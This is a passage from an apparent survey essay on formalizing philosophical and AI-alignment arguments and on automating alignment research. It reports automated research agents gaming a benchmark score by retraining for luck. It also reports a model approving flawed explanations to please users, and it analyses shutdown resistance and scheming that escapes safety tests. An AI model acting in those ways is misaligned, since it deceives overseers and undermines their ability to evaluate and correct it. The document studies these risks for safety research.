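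Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, tested 17 models on 327 items from a logic textbook. For each item, a model received the text, the Lean code for everything the item depends on, and the names it should use. The best models' translations matched the reference 20.3% of the time. The true success rate is probably higher, because the checker rejects some correct translations. When the formal statement was already provided, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 74.5% of small goals and 33.3% of whole textbook theorems. The two tasks are not directly comparable, and the test predates the strongest current models. The best models rarely produced code that didn't compile. Their most common failure was code that had the right structure but didn't mean what the textbook said.

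Creating the reference translation also took a lot of human work. AI agents wrote much of it, but experts spent about six person-months on corrections and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. In one case, an agent had to translate a rule for proving that everything has some property by proving it for an arbitrary object. The object must really be arbitrary, because otherwise one could assume that one person is tall and conclude that everyone is. The textbook mentions this condition at the very end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty definition. Later, the agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert then found the missing condition.

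Models are also sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had seven models translate whole proofs, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases. One model's success rate on competition problems rose from 1.2% to 12.7% with one paraphrase, while another's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%.

Their second experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to find mistakes in an argument. They changed a single number, symbol or step in a proof, often making the proof wrong, and checked whether the translation contained the change. For changes to a number or symbol, they counted only outputs that clearly showed either the original or the changed version. In these, the five provers and general models not built specifically to translate proofs kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average. The two specialized systems kept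 it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. Given "rewrite 4 as 5²", one of them wrote 2². The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, so instructions to preserve errors might help.

These models in effect apply the principle of charity without indicating it. If one of them had translated Gödel's 1970 manuscript and supplied the clause missing from the definition of essence, as Scott did, the theory would have been consistent and Leo-II would have found no contradiction. Readers need to know whether a translation reports what the author wrote or charitably corrects it.

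### AI agents in Isabelle

In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) let agents do nearly all the work on a small theory. When Isabelle prints a formula, it sometimes has to add labels so that reading the text back in yields the same formula. An existing algorithm is supposed to add enough labels but no unnecessary ones. Its inventors had described these goals only informally, so the work included formulating the right theorems as well as proving them.

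A human expert and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote a paper version, and another agent translated both into Isabelle. The translations were about 2,000 lines long and cost about $140 each. The researchers didn't write a single line of Isabelle code, and the kernel checked every proof. They could therefore concentrate on comparing the statements with the paper versions, where they found several problems:

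- The agent had proved the main theorems in an abstract setting, without applying them to the algorithm's actual output.
- The agent claimed that the order of processing didn't matter but had fixed one particular order. This mismatch remained in the final version, although reviewers pointed it out repeatedly.
- In translating the human version, the agent stated assumptions about a test before defining the test. Someone could have used them to derive a contradiction, though the proofs did not.

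The agent ran simulated peer reviews of its version of the paper. These caught some errors, but human reviewers found more. In the first draft, for example, the theorem that no label is unnecessary was trivially true because of a misplaced "there is".

But the agent also improved the choice of theorems. The expert had assumed that the claim about unnecessary labels was too trivial to need a separate statement. The expert saw from the agent's draft that it did need one, and then proved the claim. A model can help work out what the formal statement should be, at least for an algorithm whose purpose is clear.

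### Why philosophy has fewer checks

Mathematicians have several ways to avoid or catch a bad translation. Lean's library already contains standard definitions of groups and prime numbers, so the translator rarely has to write them. People can calculate examples and compare them with known results. They can also check a definition against theorems that must hold if it is correct. When the agent working on the logic textbook couldn't prove that its rule behaved properly, the expert knew the theorem was true and could look for the fault in the definition.

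No such theorem was available when Nitpick refuted the first version of Lowe's argument, so the mistake might have been in the translation or in Lowe's own reasoning. Philosophers have no agreed formal definition of "depends on", and they dispute the argument's conclusion, so they can't use it to test a definition. The same goes for "agent", "goal" and "manipulate" in arguments about AI.

One way to avoid the problem is to start from a text that is already formal. When Benzmüller used Claude to transfer the study of Gödel's argument from Isabelle to Lean, a program could compare the statements in the two versions. A program can't compare an English argument with its translation in this way, but several people or models could translate the argument independently, as two researchers did with the conjecture about natural latents, and a prover could look for differences between the translations.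 Differences would reveal ambiguous sentences. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the translations are faithful, especially among models that tend to fix the same flaws in an argument without saying so.

### One sentence about shutdown

We can formalize the sentence "a capable agent will resist shutdown" by supposing that someone is about to press an agent's shutdown button. If the agent does nothing, it ends up off. If it blocks the button, it can bring about any one of nine other outcomes, such as finishing its task or collecting coins. The agent ranks all ten outcomes from best to worst, without ties. "Capable" means the agent brings about the outcome it ranks highest, and "resist" means it blocks the button.

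These definitions already settle several disputed questions, but the word "will" can still mean at least two things. In the formulas below, *r* stands for a ranking and # for "the number of":

```
Every ranking:  ∀r. Blocks(r)
Most rankings:  #{r | Blocks(r)} > ½ · #{r}
```

The claim that an agent blocks the button under every ranking of the ten outcomes is false, because an agent that ranks being off highest does not block it. The claim that an agent blocks the button under most rankings is true. Each outcome comes first in equally many rankings, so being off comes first in one tenth of them, and the agent blocks the button in the other nine tenths. A model finder could refute the first claim, and a proof assistant could check the proof of the second.

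Neither result settles whether capable AI systems will resist shutdown. The figure of 90% applies to them only if training is equally likely to produce any of the rankings, which is close to the assumption Thorstad disputes in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. The figure also depends on how the translator counts outcomes, which the English sentence doesn't specify. If the agent can choose among nine ways of leaving its work before it shuts down, and the translator counts each as a separate outcome, then the agent is off in nine of the eighteen outcomes. It blocks the button in exactly half of the rankings, so "most rankings" is false.

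The principle of charity doesn't determine the choice either. Suppose someone argues that a capable agent will resist shutdown, that Alpha is a capable agent, and that Alpha will therefore resist shutdown. With "every ranking", the argument is valid but its first premise is false. With "most rankings" and ten outcomes, the premise is true but the conclusion is at best probable. The choice then depends on whether the interpreter wants a valid argument or a true premise. A translator who handles each sentence separately might even use both readings without noticing. A prover would reveal the mismatch once someone combined the sentences, but it couldn't determine which claim the speaker meant to defend.

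## Judging premises, concepts and research directions

Even if everyone agrees on a translation and a prover has derived a conclusion from it, people still have to decide whether to believe the conclusion. They also have to decide which concepts to formalize and which research to do. Unlike provers, language models can produce answers to these questions, but it is hard to tell whether the answers are any good.

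### What a proof leaves open

The toy argument proves that Alpha seeks power if we add the premise that every agent seeks power when power would help it. Suppose researchers watch Alpha for a year and see no sign that it seeks power. Some will trust what they saw and use the proof to reject a premise, while others will trust the premises and use the same proof to conclude that Alpha is hiding something.

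Every valid argument leaves people with this choice:

1. If an argument is valid, its premises and the negation of its conclusion cannot all be true.
2. People who want to be consistent must therefore accept the conclusion or doubt at least one premise.
3. The proof fits both responses equally well. Anyone can turn a proof of C from P and Q into a proof of not-Q from P and not-C.
4. The reasons for preferring one response have to come from outside the proof.

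A proof of the disputed premise will usually have premises of its own, which also need judging. Truths of logic need no further premises, but they are true whatever AI systems are like, so they cannot imply that a particular system seeks power.

### When proofs change minds

One reply is that proofs still change opinions, because they show what people must give up to hold each position. For example, the mere addition paradox involves four claims that cannot all be true: three judgements about populations, and the transitivity of "better than". Since at least one claim is false, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%. For someone who is 90% sure of each claim, they add up to only 40%, so this person must become less confident to be consistent. Their confidence in the four claims can average at most 75%. But they could remain 90% sure of three claims and drop to 30%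 on the fourth, and the proof doesn't determine which claim that should be.

In the disputes described so far, proofs produced agreement when one of the options required people to give up almost nothing. Adding one natural clause repaired Gödel's definition of essence, and nobody seems to have defended the original. Similarly, Arlegi's counterexample to the theorem about ranking sets left nothing to defend, because the theorem was a claim about what follows from certain axioms.

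Proofs were much less persuasive when every option meant giving up a claim people cared about. People who accepted the same proofs still disagreed about transitivity, the shutdown theorems and whether modal collapse is a flaw. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a proof is most persuasive when people care little about one of the claims it puts in doubt.

A prover can also find an option that looks less objectionable, such as weakening transitivity instead of abandoning it. Whether it really is less objectionable is again a matter of judgement.

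### How people decide what to give up

Philosophers usually make such decisions by going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases. They might start with the principle that knowledge is justified true belief, and then consider someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. This person has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time, so either the principle or the judgement has to change. The aim is a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and judgements fit together as well as possible. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can still disagree about which way of fitting them together is best.

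Some questions may not have an objectively correct answer. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People's existing moral views may allow several consistent answers, but people may care a great deal about which one an AI system acts on. A system could then reason without mistakes and reach a conclusion that people would reject even after careful thought. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason about such questions the way people would, and worries more about whether they will.

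The concept of manipulation, which most definitions of corrigibility rely on, is an urgent case. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it is less clear whether an emotional appeal is. An AI system that is unsure whether its plan is manipulative could ask the people involved. But if it can predict that they will approve of the plan under one description and object under another, choosing a description amounts to choosing their answer, which may itself be manipulation.

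### Why conceptual research may be harder to automate

In the essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that evaluation is the main obstacle. Developers who can recognize good work can train a model to produce it, or at least notice when the model fails and try something else. If they cannot recognize good work, the model may learn to flatter them or cheat. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, where experiments eventually settle many disputes. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and disagreements in philosophy and politics often last for centuries.

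Evaluating an AI system's work can also be harder than evaluating a colleague's. Researchers often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to solve the problem, which partly makes up for weaknesses in their own checking. They have less evidence that an AI system is honestly trying.

Philosophical reasoning may be the hardest kind to test. Researchers can test a forecaster on short-term predictions before trusting its long-term ones, and they can test a method for assessing safety on systems that could do little harm. Ethics has no easier questions whose answers eventually become known. However, Carlsmith considers current models decent at philosophy, and conceptual research does not have to wait for slow experiments.

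Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first, and then have the automated researchers improve the methods for evaluating everything else. They could work on three kinds of methods:

- **Scalable oversight:** AI systems help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to evaluate alone, for example by dividing it into smaller questions or by debating its flaws.
- **Studies of generalization:** Researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. The results are evidence about how it will do on problems they cannot check.
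- **Interpretability:** Researchers examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is trying to mislead them.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this plan can produce AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. Making superintelligent systems safe would probably require such advances, but by then people would have the automated researchers to help.

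One commenter on the essay pointed out a problem with studying generalization. Suppose a model learns to evaluate alignment proposals at difficulty levels 1 and 2, where people can check the answers. It might have learned to recognize good proposals, or proposals that look good to people. The two are nearly the same at these levels, so tests there can't show which one the model learned. They differ more at level 3, where nobody can check the answers.

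Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they need it to automate other valuable work. Another commenter objected that companies can often just wait for results. An investor could give an AI system $100,000, ask it to make $1 billion, and reward it a year after withdrawing the money if nobody has discovered fraud. The investor doesn't need to understand the business plan. Nobody can evaluate a plan for controlling superintelligence this way, because failure might leave no one able to correct it. Companies may therefore have less economic incentive to solve the evaluation problem than Carlsmith hopes.

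### Finding a flaw and knowing there is none

A third commenter argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two very different figures, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between cells, which can happen before any cell reabsorbs it. Repeating both experiments would probably confirm both figures, so someone has to think of the possibility that one of them measured the wrong thing.

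Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such ideas, but replied that they can test this one once somebody proposes it, so it does not count as conceptual research in his sense.

The commenter then raised a stronger objection. If a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea and the system names one, the researcher can usually check whether it is right, but an answer that nothing is missing gives the researcher nothing specific to check. The commenter had seen language models approve of an explanation that contained a serious confusion, apparently to please the person who wrote it.

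Model finders have the same asymmetry, but in logic a proof can guarantee that no countermodel of any size exists. Nobody knows what could similarly guarantee that a definition of corrigibility has overlooked nothing important. The results of Singh's eight tests, for example, could not have revealed that a test for harmless maxims was missing.

In the same discussion, others suggested a lower standard, that the system should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. Carlsmith added that the same difficulty arises outside alignment. A company that asks a model for a better neural network design cannot know whether the model has overlooked a much better one. That is true, but the company would lose only some efficiency, whereas overlooking an objection to a safety argument could make the whole argument worthless.

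Researchers can at least estimate how often a reviewer misses errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If the second team finds 18 of 20 hidden errors, that is some evidence that it reads carefully. But people can hide only the kinds of errors they can think of, so the estimate doesn't cover the worrying errors, which are the kinds nobody has thought of.

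### Removing confusion

Before anyone can judge a premise, its terms have to be clear. Researchers disagree about how much formalization helps with this. Shimi summed up one side as "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". In this view, mathematical models are tools for improving people's informal understanding, but people easily forget this because the models look much more like serious research than the intuitions behind them do. Shimi also doubted that researchers could formalize all the relevant philosophy before powerful AI arrives, or that the results would apply to neural networks.

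Rob Bensinger, replying for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which developed much of agent foundations, defended moving from philosophy to mathematics. When MIRI researchers tried to sketch how to align a very capable AI system, they immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and about what would happen if an agent acted differently. They studied those puzzles formally to become less confused, without expecting the theorems to be part of the finished system. Similarly, someone who didn't know whether a computer could play chess even in principle would be unlikely to design a good chess program, although knowing the answer is not enough to design one.

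Bensinger and Shimi both discuss Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which is a good example of formalization removing a confusion. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Ordinary probability theory has a notation for the first fact only. Pearl added one for interventions:

```
P(storm | needle is low)        high
P(storm | do(needle is low))    no higher than usual
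```

With this notation and a diagram of which things cause which, people can calculate when they can use evidence about something to predict the effect of changing it. Bensinger sees this as a case where formalizing and removing confusion were the same achievement. Shimi replied that even this theory may not be final, because researchers at MIRI had later questioned some of its assumptions.

Formalization has both helped and harmed in the cases above. It showed that the dispute about the twins was over which quantity to maximize. But the theorem about utility indifference could easily have given people false confidence in the agent before someone thought of the arm that presses the button.

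In each of these cases, a person had to compare the formal definition with the informal concept, because a prover has no access to the concept. A language model can make the comparison because it has been trained on a great deal of text that uses words such as "manipulate", but how reliably it does so is an open question.

### How correct research could lead to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people should not expect to notice if AI systems do this kind of work badly. They assume that the systems are not scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. The systems' task is to estimate how likely the next generation of AI is to scheme.

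They are especially concerned about two parts of this task. The first is deciding what an experiment shows about behaviour that nobody can safely observe, since researchers can't give a system the power to cause a disaster and see what it does. The second is combining many uncertain results. Suppose a system is scheming and each of ten tests has a 10% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong. If every test misses the scheming when the theory is wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%, even if each paper describes its own test correctly.

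AI-written research could make both problems worse. Many copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully. Training on people's approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Models may make some errors that no human would. For example, a model might put a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the test to the system it is testing.

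People have often misjudged research too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. There may not be time to correct a mistaken safety assessment in the same way.

One criticism of debate is also relevant to theorem provers. In a well-known debate proposal, two AI systems break a claim down into a deductive argument, and a human judge checks only the step they disagree about. That works if the claim follows from steps that are each true or false. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, so a judge could approve every step and still accept a badly overconfident final estimate. A prover can check the arithmetic, but not whether tests assumed to be independent really are.

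This is only an argument about what might happen, but several tests from 2026 were designed to measure how well current models judge research.

### Can models recognize good research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for experiments, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. In each of the test's 92 pairs, one researcher was very confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

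Even 60% is not clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would typically score close to 60%. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

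If that figure comes from the same runs, Fable 5 was right about only a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

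Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The disagreement among the researchers may be the more important result for conceptual work. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs, and Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised scores with another pair's. Agreement across all preferences was 49%, so discussion alone had not brought different pairs closer together. It rose to 68% only for preferences in which the researchers were very confident, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 77% figure therefore applies to an unusually easy selection of cases.

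Recordings of the discussions revealed why the researchers disagreed:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
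| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

More careful reading and a better search of the literature could have removed about a third of these disagreements, and AI systems should be good at helping with both. The two largest categories, however, are disagreements about expectations and about how much novelty is worth compared with feasibility. Running the experiments might settle some of the first kind, but even perfect forecasts would not settle the second.

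A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. More time might well improve their judgements, but the labels would still be opinions, because nobody carried out the 50 projects to find out which were worthwhile. All the proposals were also for experiments, so the test may be weak evidence of whether a model can recognize a promising definition of manipulation. Researchers might agree even less about such definitions.

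### Other ways of scoring judgement

Other tests use different standards for the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. The labels are the reviewers' soundness scores, which a model has to predict from the proposal alone. The test is much larger than TASTE, but it doesn't test whether the research question is important.

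The test in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations instead of by expert ratings. This measures influence more directly, since researchers tend to cite work they build on, but they also cite fashionable work and work they want to refute. The problem is worse for conceptual research, because there may never be an experiment that shows which influential ideas were right.

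Cooper and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of work. Their index combines three tests that use arguments like those common in philosophy and AI forecasting. One is the decision theory test described earlier, whose questions have correct answers. For their main dataset, LMCA, experts rated conceptual arguments for which no correct answer is available. A model that did well on both would be a useful critic, but LMCA measures only agreement with those experts, so a model would lose points for avoiding a mistake they share.

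### Where failures can be measured

Automated researchers do far better when a benchmark replaces the human judge. The clearest example is the study of ten alignment failures mentioned at the beginning, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, tested them, and shared their results. Their score depended on how much they improved the model on three to five benchmarks, and it was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement.

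For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

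Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This is compatible with TASTE, where models could barely recognize the proposals that researchers preferred, because agents that can test 150 ideas don't need to know in advance which one is good. Conceptual research has no such test, so if a system generated 150 definitions of corrigibility, someone would still have to choose among them.

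Monitors found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. That is easy to recognize as cheating when everyone knows what the score is supposed to measure. It would be harder to recognize cheating if an AI system reworded a weak argument until a reviewer happened to accept it, because people also improve arguments honestly by rewording them.

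People had done the conceptual work before the agents started. They chose the ten failures, decided what counted as an instance of each, and inspected examples from every benchmark by hand. They defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. This definition doesn't cover a model that misleads people with carefully selected truths. Nayebi's rule about truthfulness has the same gap. The agents could have reduced deception to zero on these benchmarks without making such a model any more honest. Testing more training methods would not have revealed the problem, because every score depended on the same definition.
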